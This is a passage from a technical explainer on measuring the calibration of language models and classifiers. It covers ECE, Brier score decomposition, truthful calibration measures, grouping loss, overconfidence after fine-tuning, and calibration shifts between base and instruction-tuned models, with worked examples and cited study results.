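Language models can also produce nearly constant confidence without any recalibration. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state a near-maximum percentage more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared Qwen2-VL's stated confidence with confidence computed from its internal signals. On clean images, the model was 99% accurate and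 the two kinds of confidence were indistinguishable in reliability diagrams. Yet AUROC was 0.49 for the stated confidence, no better than chance, and 0.92 for the internal one.

### What the constant gains and loses

In the example with 100 answers, 75 are right, so mean replacement gives every answer a confidence of 0.75. ECE falls from 0.08 to zero. AUROC falls from 0.64 to 0.5, because every right answer now ties with every wrong one. The Brier score rises only from 0.1855 to 0.1875.

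A standard decomposition from weather forecasting explains why the rise is so small. Take a group of answers with the same confidence c, a share a of which are right. Right answers cost (1 − c)² each and wrong ones c², so the group's average is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second would remain even if the confidence matched the accuracy exactly. Averaged over all groups, this second term equals ā(1 − ā), where ā is the overall accuracy, minus the variance of the groups' accuracies. With w for each group's share of the answers, the whole score is then

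Brier score = Σ w(c − a)² − Σ w(a − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The three parts are the calibration term, the resolution and the base uncertainty. Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between groups, and higher resolution lowers the score.

| Confidence | Accuracy | Share w | w(c − a)² | w(a − 0.75)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.00605 | 0.00405 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.00075 | 0.00075 |
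| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.00050 | 0.00450 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.0073 | 0.0093 |

The base uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and 0.0073 − 0.0093 + 0.1875 gives the original score of 0.1855. Constant confidence removes the calibration term of 0.0073 but also loses the resolution of 0.0093, so the score gets worse by 0.002. Correcting each group's confidence separately keeps the resolution, so it lowered the score to 0.178.

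Replacing a model's own confidences with a constant can improve a proper score. In this example, it lowers NLL from 0.582 to 0.562, because NLL heavily penalizes the eight wrong answers at 0.95. This is not a flaw in NLL, since the original confidences, taken at face value, were worse than a single average. But temperature scaling reduces NLL to 0.541, which no constant can match. Detecting an uninformative constant therefore requires comparing it with the recalibrated model rather than the original.

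AUROC detects constant confidence directly, which is why *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both report it alongside ECE. It also measures how useful confidence is for withholding doubtful answers. In the example, keeping only the answers at 0.95 cuts the error rate from 25% to 16%, but also withholds 33 of the 75 right answers. Constant confidence gives no basis for choosing which answers to withhold.

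Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% would require discarding 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would require discarding about 28%.

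### Why ECE is not a proper scoring rule

With unlimited data, a model gets an ECE of zero by reporting either the true probabilities or a constant confidence equal to its accuracy. The lowest ECE therefore doesn't identify the true probabilities, whereas the lowest NLL or Brier score does. On a finite test set, the constant scores better on average than the true probabilities. For example, on 500 questions with ten equal-count bins, a model that reports true probabilities spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 has an expected ECE of 4.4 percentage points from chance alone. A constant confidence of 0.75 has an expected ECE of only 1.5 points, because all the answers share one bin and more of the chance errors cancel.

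Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) proved in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing every prediction with the average prediction never raises ECE, its binned versions, smooth calibration error or the distance from calibration, whatever the outcomes. They call a measure truthful if its expected value is lowest when the predictions are the true probabilities, and they found that no calibration measure known at the time was truthful.

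This trick does not require knowing the model's accuracy. In the example, giving every answer the average confidence of 0.81 lowers ECE from 0.08 to 0.06, although the model remains overconfident and its confidence no longer carries any information.

The Brier score is truthful, but it is not a calibration measure, because it does not approach zero for a calibrated model as the test set grows. Hartline and colleagues wanted a measure with both properties. Their averaged two-bin calibration error, ATB, picks a threshold q between 0 and 1 and splits the answers into those with confidence below q and the rest. With cᵢ for confidence and aᵢ for the outcome, it computes

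(1/n²) · [(Σ_{cᵢ<q} (cᵢ − aᵢ))² + (Σ_{cᵢ≥q} (cᵢ − aᵢ))²]

and averages this over all thresholds. In the example, a threshold of 0.6 separates the 20 answers at 0.55, whose errors add up to −1, from the other 80, whose errors add up to 7. This gives (1 + 49) / 10,000 = 0.005, and the average over all thresholds is 0.0038.

ATB is truthful because of how it weights the bins. The usual squared version of ECE divides each bin's squared sum by the number of answers in the bin. Chance then adds roughly p(1 − p)/n for every occupied bin, so it adds about ten times as much to the score of a model that uses ten bins as to that of a model with constant confidence. ATB leaves out this division. The variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances, so chance contributes the same amount however the answers are grouped. The predictions affect only the rest of the score, which is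 zero when they are the true probabilities.

The guarantee applies to the average over many test sets. On a single test set, a constant that happens to equal the observed accuracy still has an ATB of zero. Reporting the true chances may also lower the average ATB only slightly. If the true chances in the example are 0.84, 0.70 and 0.60, reporting them gives an average ATB of 0.00178 on random sets of 100 answers, compared with 0.00188 for a constant 0.75. These averages are the forecasts' Brier scores, 0.178 and 0.188, divided by 100.

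*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to questions with several options. A truthful measure for yes-or-no forecasts stops being truthful when applied to the confidence in the top answer, because a model can also change which answer it gives. An answer with a 0.5 chance of being right adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the noise, while one with a 0.25 chance adds 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Giving the worse answer, with an accurate confidence of 0.25, can therefore improve the score. Adding a small penalty, the share of wrong answers divided by n, restores truthfulness.

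Lu and colleagues tested the corrected measure on image classifiers after temperature scaling. With the standard top-answer error, changing the number of bins could reverse which models looked better, while the truthful measures ranked them consistently. The result assumes that the models are nearly calibrated, and Lu and colleagues warn that this may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) instead considers forecasts made one after another, and subtracts an allowance for sampling error from an existing measure to make it approximately truthful.

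### Other options and hidden groups

A Brier score computed only on the chosen answer leaves out the other options, just as top-answer ECE does. Chidambaram and Ge illustrate this with a model that is always wrong but barely confident. With four options, such a model might assign a probability of 0.26 to a wrong option and about 0.247 to each of the others. Its top-answer Brier score is 0.26² = 0.068, much better than the 0.186 of the example. Summed over all four options, its Brier score is 0.757, compared with 0.371 for the example. With 1,000 classes, its confidence would be about 0.001, so its ECE would also be close to zero. Top-answer scores are therefore safe for comparing confidences attached to the same answers, but not for comparing models that answer differently.

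Calibration can also fail within groups of questions even if it holds on average. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about academic citations. If the two errors offset each other at every confidence level, the model is perfectly calibrated overall.

Grouping loss is the part of the Brier score that comes from giving the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. Suppose the 30 answers at 0.75 in the example cover two topics, with 18 of 20 right on one and 3 of 10 on the other. Lowering all 30 confidences to 0.70 would calibrate them as a set, although accuracy is 90% on the first topic and 30% on the second. Using 0.90 and 0.30 instead would lower the Brier score over all 100 answers by a further 0.024, more than three times the calibration term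 of 0.0073. ECE does not measure this loss, and finer bins would not help because the two topics have the same confidence.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found such differences in Mistral-7B, an open language model. They asked it for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and computed its confidence from how consistent its repeated answers were. The overall reliability curve was close to the diagonal. But when they split the results by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Recalibrating each group separately improved the Brier score and the grouping loss.

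Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows the true chance of a right answer to each question. Researchers have to estimate it by splitting the questions into groups and comparing accuracy between them, and the estimate is too low if the split misses the relevant difference. On the birth dates, the estimate was only about 2% of the Brier score, compared with 12% for calibration loss, despite the large differences between nationalities. *Beyond calibration* (2022), however, found more grouping loss than calibration loss in the image classifier ConvNeXt. It also found that substantial differences between groups remained in image and language models after recalibration.

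### Calibration loss as a share of a proper score

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that researchers should compare models by a proper score and use calibration measures only to diagnose a model during development. They object to ECE partly because it uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, which does not come from any proper score, unlike the squared gap, which is the calibration term of the Brier score.

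Their alternative is to measure how much recalibration would help. One fits a recalibration method on separate data, or by cross-validation, and computes a proper score before and after applying it. The improvement is the calibration loss, and dividing it by the original score gives the relative calibration loss. In the example, temperature scaling reduces NLL from 0.582 to 0.541, so about 7% of the original NLL is calibration loss. The constant has zero calibration loss, but its NLL stays at 0.562, so reporting the score together with the loss shows that it is worse than the recalibrated model.

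Ferrer and Ramos also divide NLL by the score of a system that ignores its input and always reports how common each class is. A normalised value above 1 means the model's probabilities, taken as they are, score worse than that system's. The table gives some of their results on real data.

| Model and task | Top-answer ECE (%) | Relative calibration loss (%) | Normalised NLL before | Normalised NLL after |
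|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews, no examples in the prompt | 20.0 | 46.0 | 0.917 | 0.495 |
| GPT-2, film reviews, four examples in the prompt | 34.4 | 62.4 | 1.073 | 0.404 |
| Speech system, FVCAUS dataset | 1.8 | 99.6 | 1.966 | 0.008 |
| RepVGG image classifier, CIFAR-100 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.198 |

The speech system has the lowest ECE, yet nearly all of its NLL comes from miscalibration, and recalibration makes it almost perfect. ECE is an absolute average, so it can be small when one class is rare, because even a system that ignores its input then makes few errors. In contrast, recalibration barely improves RepVGG's predictions, even though its ECE suggests a modest problem.

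The results for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, show why the score after recalibration matters. Adding four examples to the prompt worsens both ECE and NLL before recalibration, but after recalibration the four-example version is clearly better. Its probabilities contained more information about the right answer, but their scale was distorted in a way that was easy to correct.

Relative calibration loss depends on the recalibration method. In simulations by Ferrer and Ramos, temperature scaling could not correct errors caused by a change in how common the classes were, so the loss computed with it was too low. On a test set of 400 answers, histogram binning fitted by cross-validation made some predictions worse, which gave a negative loss. A low value may therefore mean either that the model is calibrated or that the recalibration method does not suit its errors.

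### The case for ECE

ECE is easier to interpret than a proper score because it is an average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. An NLL of 0.58 has no such direct meaning, because the lowest value any model could reach depends on how ambiguous the questions are, which is usually unknown. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) describe how a model can get a low ECE by always reporting the same confidence, but they still consider ECE a good indicator in most cases.

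Proper scores also mix calibration with accuracy. If a new fine-tuning method raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 75%, the model's NLL may fall even though its calibration is no better. A reader told that an answer has an 80% chance of being right wants to know whether such answers are right 80% of the time, and ECE addresses this directly. Ferrer and Ramos would reply that the more accurate model may still be the better choice. On the CIFAR-10 images, an uncalibrated RepVGG had a lower NLL than a calibrated ResNet-20, even though miscalibration accounted for 20% of RepVGG's NLL.

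ECE also matters because it limits how much people can lose by acting on forecasts as if they were true probabilities. *U-Calibration* (2023) proves that their regret is at most four times the calibration error for any decision with bounded payoffs. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) cites a related result that anyone could gain at most twice the ECE by recalibrating the forecasts first. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, an ECE of 0.08 limits this gain to 0.16 per decision. The bound requires the exact ECE, since a binned estimate can miss errors that cancel within a bin. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the bound is also loose, so the actual gain may be much smaller.

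The 100 answers illustrate this guarantee and its limits. Suppose an undetected wrong answer adds a loss of 1, and a check, which always finds the error, adds 0.1. Checking an answer then reduces the expected loss if the answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A user who trusts the original confidences accepts the 50 answers at 0.95, eight of which are wrong, and checks the rest, for a total loss of 8 + 5 = 13. With either calibrated confidences or the constant, the user would check everything, for a total loss of 10. Overconfidence therefore adds 3 to the total loss, or 0.03 per answer.

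If a check costs 0.2 instead, a user given the constant confidence still checks everything, at a cost of 20. A user given the original confidences makes the same checks as before, at a cost of 8 + 10 = 18, and correcting those confidences would not change any decision. The model with an ECE of 0.08 is now more useful than the one with an ECE of zero.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) separates these two kinds of loss mathematically. Recalibration can remove only the part of the regret that comes from miscalibration, which is also the only part that ECE limits. The rest comes from giving the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right.

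## Classifiers fine-tuned on a single task

A common use of fine-tuning is to turn a language model into a classifier, which assigns each text one of a few fixed labels. A classifier fine-tuned on a small training set is usually overconfident, because higher confidence keeps lowering the training loss even after the model has stopped getting better at the task.

### Why confidence keeps rising

Take a task with two labels, and let d be the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the other. The probability of the correct label is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), and the loss on that example is

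loss = log(1 + exp(−d))

The model classifies the example correctly once d is above zero, but the loss approaches zero only as d goes to infinity. The slope of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − p), so at p = 0.88 the gradient that increases d is still 12% of its maximum size.

Early in fine-tuning, the model gets some training examples wrong, and these errors limit how large the logits grow, because doubling all the logits would lower the loss on the right answers but raise it on the wrong ones. A model with millions of parameters can soon classify all of a few thousand examples correctly, especially if it sees each one several times. After that, doubling the logits lowers the loss on every training example without changing any answers, so further training tends to enlarge them. The model still makes mistakes on new questions, and the larger logits make it more confident in those mistakes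 too.

Suppose a model gets every training example right but only 80% of the test questions. Suppose also that d has the same magnitude for every example and is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. The table shows what happens as training scales up the logits.

| Size of d | Confidence | Training loss | Test ECE (%) | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 6.9 | 0.513 |
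| 1.39 | 0.800 | 0.223 | 0.0 | 0.500 |
| 2.00 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 8.1 | 0.527 |
| 4.00 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 18.2 | 0.818 |
| 6.00 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 19.8 | 1.202 |

Training loss falls from row to row, while test accuracy stays at 80%. Test NLL is lowest where confidence equals accuracy and then rises without limit. ECE levels off near 20% because an overconfident model's ECE cannot exceed its error rate. Early stopping on validation accuracy would not help here, since accuracy is the same in every row, but early stopping on validation NLL would select the second row.

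Real fine-tuned models come close to this ceiling. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for Meta's open model Llama3-8B on five multiple-choice datasets.

| Dataset | Training examples | Error rate (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 580 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18.6 | 16.5 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 15.5 | 14.8 |
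| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 15.2 | 11.2 |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 9.9 | 9.5 |

If the model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which here gives between 96% and 99.6%. With confidence this close to 100%, ECE is close to the error rate. On WinoGrande, training on about four times as many examples reduced ECE from 20.5% to 14.8%. By the same calculation, mean confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.3%, so ECE fell because accuracy improved, not because the model became less confident.

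Early studies of smaller models disagreed about how poorly calibrated they were after fine-tuning. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two models with about 110 million parameters, on three tasks and found an ECE of only 1.8% to 2.7% on test data from the same source as the training data. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, found that fine-tuned RoBERTa models were usually not well calibrated. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, tracked accuracy and confidence while varying six factors, including the number of training steps, examples and adjustable parameters. At first both rose, and ECE went up or down depending on which rose faster. Later, accuracy levelled off while confidence and ECE kept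 rising. They argue that a model can have a low ECE on familiar data because it is highly accurate and highly confident in everything. Their T5 model, for example, was right on 86.5% of questions from MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Its average confidence was 97% when right and 84% when wrong.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, models with more adjustable parameters became more confident. LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, so it might be better calibrated. In *HypeLoRA*, Trojan and Gebala (2026) compared the two on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English classification datasets. They call their model RoBERTa-large but report a hidden size of 768, which is that of the smaller RoBERTa-base. The table shows ten-bin ECE for five of the tasks, with the spread across training runs.

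| Task | What the model decides | Training examples | ECE, full fine-tuning (%) | ECE, LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | 8,500 | 13.6 ± 0.8 | 12.0 ± 2.5 |
| SST-2 | Is the sentence positive or negative? | 67,000 | 3.5 ± 1.7 | 4.6 ± 0.1 |
| QNLI | Does the text answer the question? | 105,000 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 3.6 ± 1.1 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 11.1 ± 2.3 | 8.8 ± 1.2 |
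| RTE | Does one sentence follow from the other? | 2,500 | 10.4 ± 4.5 | 12.4 ± 0.7 |

LoRA had the lower ECE on three of these tasks and full fine-tuning on two. On the sixth task, MNLI, LoRA had both a lower ECE and a lower Brier score. LoRA also matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning in task performance, including on SST-2 and RTE, where its calibration was worse, so better task performance did not reliably come with better calibration.

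Most of these differences are too small to mean much. On every task in the table except QNLI, the difference is no larger than the spread between runs of the noisier method. The limited size of the test sets adds more noise. Researchers usually score GLUE models on the validation sets, and the one for RTE has only 277 examples. At an accuracy near 87%, this gives accuracy a standard error of 2 percentage points, as large as the difference in ECE between the two methods.

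The difference on QNLI is real. Accuracy was 92.6% with full fine-tuning and 93.1% with LoRA, while the Brier scores, summed over both labels, were 0.145 and 0.114. The fully fine-tuned model had an ECE of 7.2% and an error rate of 7.4%, so it must have been almost certain of nearly every answer. Its confidences were worse than a constant confidence equal to its accuracy, which would give a Brier score of 2 × 0.926 × 0.074, or about 0.137. LoRA's confidences, taken at face value, were more useful than a constant equal to its own accuracy, which would score about 0.128.

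Longer training worsened ECE in every setup that Trojan and Gebala followed over time, even while task scores were still improving. To improve calibration, they also tried generating the adapter's matrices with a second network shared by all layers. Generating both matrices gave about the same ECE as ordinary LoRA. A more restricted version kept matrix A at its random starting values and generated only B. The better form of this version lowered ECE from 12.0% to 10.0% on CoLA and from 4.6% to 2.8% on SST-2. It also lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 95.0% to 94.6%, and the CoLA score, a correlation between predictions and labels, from 0.64 to 0.61.

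These results are consistent with the idea that a model becomes less overconfident when it has less freedom to fit its training examples. They don't establish this, because the restriction also adds randomness and changes how training proceeds, and Trojan and Gebala don't determine which of these matters.

### Training on what the model already knows

A pretrained language model can often answer many of the training questions before fine-tuning. For those questions d is already positive, so further training mostly adds confidence. Wang and colleagues tested whether these questions contribute to overconfidence.

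Wang and colleagues first sorted the OpenBookQA training questions by how reliably Llama3-8B already answered them. They gave the model each question under ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples, and collected both its most likely answer and randomly sampled answers. A question counted as known if the most likely answer was right under every prompt, and as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even when sampled. They left out the questions in between and built six training sets of equal size, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known questions in steps of one fifth. They then fine-tuned the model on each set.

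ECE rose with the share of known questions, and even replacing one fifth of the unknown questions with known ones raised it. Accuracy showed no regular trend. The same pattern in ECE appeared in tests on other datasets, with three other language models, and with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

When the model was trained only on known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing. When it was trained only on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. By step 600, the model trained on known questions had an average confidence above 85% even in its wrong answers. It was also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions. Temperature scaling barely changes AUROC, so it could not have closed most of that gap.

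Wang and colleagues conclude that new knowledge improves calibration. But the unknown questions were also harder, and probably included more that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Any hard-to-fit example limits the growth of the logits, whether or not it contains new knowledge, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. Removing known questions is also not a reliable remedy, since deleting a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

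Their remedy, CogCalib, keeps all the data but adds a penalty on confidence for known examples. During training, it treats an example as known if its loss is below a threshold, which it updates as the model learns. The penalty can be label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct label to the others. With two labels and a target of 0.95 instead of 1, the loss is lowest at d = 2.94 rather than at infinity, so training no longer increases d without limit.

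With label smoothing as the penalty, ECE fell from 11.2% to 2.5% on OpenBookQA and from 20.5% to 8.9% on the small WinoGrande set, and accuracy rose slightly on both. Applying the penalty instead to every example lowered accuracy, which suggests that the model needs the full training signal on questions it cannot yet answer.

CogCalib also beat temperature scaling by a wide margin, but that comparison is less convincing. On BoolQ, a temperature fitted on 1,000 held-out questions reduced ECE only from 9.5% to 7.7%. When a model is overconfident throughout, one well-chosen temperature should remove most of the error on new questions from the same dataset, so the baseline was probably poorly fitted. Wang and colleagues describe choosing the temperature to minimise ECE rather than the usual NLL.

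### Shortcuts and low ECE

Some fine-tuned classifiers reach a very low ECE. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) examined whether these models also decide on a sound basis. They fine-tuned five pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text classification datasets and measured how often each model relied on shortcuts, which are superficial cues that happen to correlate with a label in the data.

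To identify shortcuts, they estimated how much each word contributed to a prediction and took the top three. They counted the prediction as relying on a shortcut if these words were among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset.

On AG News, where the task is to sort news stories by topic, 92% to 97% of predictions relied on shortcuts, yet all five models had an ECE of about 1%. These shortcuts worked because words such as "president" are more common in world news, but they also caused errors. One model classified a story about the United States seeking better relations with oil-rich Venezuela as business instead of world news because it contained words typical of business stories.

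Bihani and Rayz also argue that better calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results support this only weakly. On TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by type, BERT relied on shortcuts in 97% of its predictions, more than any other model, but it also had by far the highest ECE, at 39%. Their ECE values for tasks with two labels are also hard to interpret. On SST-2, DeBERTa had an ECE of 47% and an F1 score of about 95%. F1 is close to accuracy on this dataset, and confidence in the more likely of two labels is never below 50%, so an ECE based on the chosen answer could hardly exceed 45%. The high shortcut rates do not prove that the decisions were bad either, since a word associated with a topic can be a good clue to it. The AG News results do show that a model can have a low ECE and still rely heavily on such cues.

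A classifier that is well calibrated on one dataset may be poorly calibrated on another. Suppose a classifier labels stories as business news whenever they mention oil, and 95% of such stories in its test set are about business. If it gives these answers a confidence of 0.95, it is perfectly calibrated on them. If an editor then uses it on stories from foreign correspondents, where only 60% of those mentioning oil are about business, its confidence is still 0.95 and exceeds its accuracy by 35 percentage points. Calibration depends on how often a cue occurs with a label, and testing on data from the original source doesn't establish whether that frequency will be the same elsewhere.

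Unlike Bihani and Rayz, Chen and colleagues tested their models on data from other sources. They trained T5 on MNLI and tested it on two other datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. HANS contains sentence pairs that share many words, and in half of them the overlap wrongly suggests that one follows from the other. ANLI contains examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. All values are percentages, and the temperature in the last column comes from MNLI.

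| Test data | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.5 | 94.9 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| HANS | 55.1 | 92.4 | 37.3 | 28.9 |
| ANLI | 31.3 | 85.6 | 54.3 | 44.2 |

Accuracy drops by 31 points on HANS, but mean confidence drops by less than 3, as one would expect from a model that relies on word overlap. Temperature scaling makes the model look well calibrated on MNLI, but most of the calibration error on the other two datasets remains.

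Desai and Durrett also found that the right temperature depends on the data. RoBERTa, fine-tuned to choose the most plausible continuation of a description in the SWAG dataset, needed a temperature of 1.10 on SWAG but 2.77 on HellaSWAG, a harder dataset of the same kind.

Switching from SWAG to HellaSWAG reversed which training method gave RoBERTa the lower ECE. On SWAG, ordinary fine-tuning had an ECE of 1.8%, compared with 8.8% for label smoothing. On HellaSWAG, ordinary fine-tuning had an ECE of 11.9%, compared with 2.1% for label smoothing. Label smoothing lowers the model's confidence on all questions, which worsens calibration on those it can answer but improves it on those that are too hard for it.

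Chen and colleagues found that ECE can improve on new data when the new task is easier than the training task and the model is more accurate on it.

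## Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

The classifiers in the previous section each learned a single task, but a chatbot is fine-tuned more broadly. Its developer first trains a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and answer in the way people prefer. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by preference training, in which the model learns from choices between two responses to the same request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train a second model that scores responses, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the original model on the pairs directly. Many developers release both the base model and the instruction-tuned version, so researchers can compare the two.

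The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the first well-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training, using part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The base model had an ECE of 0.007 and the post-trained model 0.074. The two versions were equally accurate on average on a separate set of multiple-choice exam questions, so the increase in ECE probably came from a change in confidence rather than accuracy.

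OpenAI binned the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one, which makes the ECE of 0.074 smaller than it would be for the chosen answers alone. If a model gives its chosen answers g too much probability on average, it gives the other three options g too little in total. The average gap per option is then 2g/4, or half of g. An ECE of 0.074 therefore corresponds to overconfidence of roughly 15 percentage points in the chosen answers.

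### Five pairs on factual questions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five pairs of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 short factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, and 9,758 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. An answer counted as right if it matched any listed name of the correct person, place or thing. For an answer of T tokens, where pₜ is the probability of token t given the tokens before it, they computed confidence as the geometric mean

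confidence = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T)^(1/T)

Each arrow in the table points from the base model to the tuned one. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the error rate among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Wrong answers at 0.95 or more | Error rate at 0.95 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3 → 41.6 | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9 → 24.8 |
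| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 → 45.6 | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 2.6 → 10.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9 → 37.9 | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6 → 25.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7 → 47.6 | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3.2 → 10.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0 → 43.4 | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7 → 23.5 |

After tuning, wrong answers given with a confidence of 0.95 or more became 10 to 35 times as common, partly because the tuned models gave more answers of every kind with high confidence. Mistral-Nemo-12B, for example, gave about three times as many answers at this confidence level, and the error rate among them also roughly tripled, so its confident errors rose about tenfold. A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of such answers. All five base models meet this standard, but none of the tuned models do.

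Two annotators checked 500 of the tuned models' confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false statements. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers at a temperature of 0.7, 68% of the confident errors recurred with the same wrong name, so agreement between samples is a poor way to find them. Among answers with confidence of 0.95 or more, agreement separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B.

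### How much of the rise comes from lower accuracy

Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in every pair, which would raise the ECE of an overconfident model even if its confidence stayed the same. If confidence is unchanged and accuracy does not rise in any bin, ECE can increase by no more than the overall fall in accuracy. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, this limit is 10.1 points, or 41% of the 24.7-point rise in ECE. The limit is 40% of the rise for Llama-3.1-8B, 38% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Qwen3-14B and 22% for Qwen3-8B. Higher confidence must account for the rest, which is more than half of the increase in every pair.

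A second set of results in the same paper makes the accuracy figures doubtful. In this set, tuning raises Mistral-7B's accuracy instead of lowering it as in the first set, from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. The base model's overall accuracy is about 36%, compared with 52% in the first set, although the questions are the same. Tuning worsens calibration in both sets. In the second, ECE rises from 0.045 to 0.312 on PopQA and from 0.036 to 0.243 on TriviaQA.

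Other comparisons also find that ECE rises without a large fall in accuracy. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested seven Gemma and Qwen pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Accuracy changed by at most 3 points, but ECE rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' mean confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

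In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU. In every pair, the tuned model had both higher accuracy and higher ECE, so lower accuracy can't explain any of the rise in ECE.

### What a mean token probability measures

The probabilities of options A to D can be read as chances of being right, but the geometric mean that Huang and colleagues used can't be read that way directly. Suppose a model has to name a composer and gives the first token of one of two likely names a probability of 0.5. The rest of the name is then almost certain, with a probability of 0.99 for each token. A two-token name gets a confidence of 0.70 and a four-token name gets 0.83, although the probability of the complete name is about 0.49 in both cases.

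The product of the token probabilities isn't a perfect substitute, because a correct answer can have several wordings. A model that splits its probability between "the United States" and "America" may give neither wording a high probability, even if the two together account for nearly all of it. The base models' low ECE shows that the geometric mean happened to track accuracy on short answers to these questions. It may not do so for another model with a different style of answering.

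One of the models tested by Huang and colleagues shows how much answer style can affect measured confidence. Supervised fine-tuning of an earlier version of Mistral-7B lengthened its answers from about 3 tokens to about 11. The number of wrong answers with a mean token probability of at least 0.95 fell from 186 to 13, which looks like a large improvement, but the number at 0.80 or above rose from 1,341 to 1,473. Ordinary words such as "the" and "is" have many alternatives, so they pull the mean for a full sentence below 0.95 even when the model assigns a high probability to the words that state the fact.

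Answer length does not explain the whole effect. Huang and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of models built from Llama-3.1-8B with public intermediate versions. Answers stayed close to 3 tokens at every stage, but the number of wrong answers with confidence of 0.95 or more rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

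### The chat template

People normally use a tuned model through a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. A base model gets plain text, so comparing the two can mix the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. Huang and colleagues therefore ran three tuned models with and without the template and counted the wrong answers given with a confidence of 0.95 or more.

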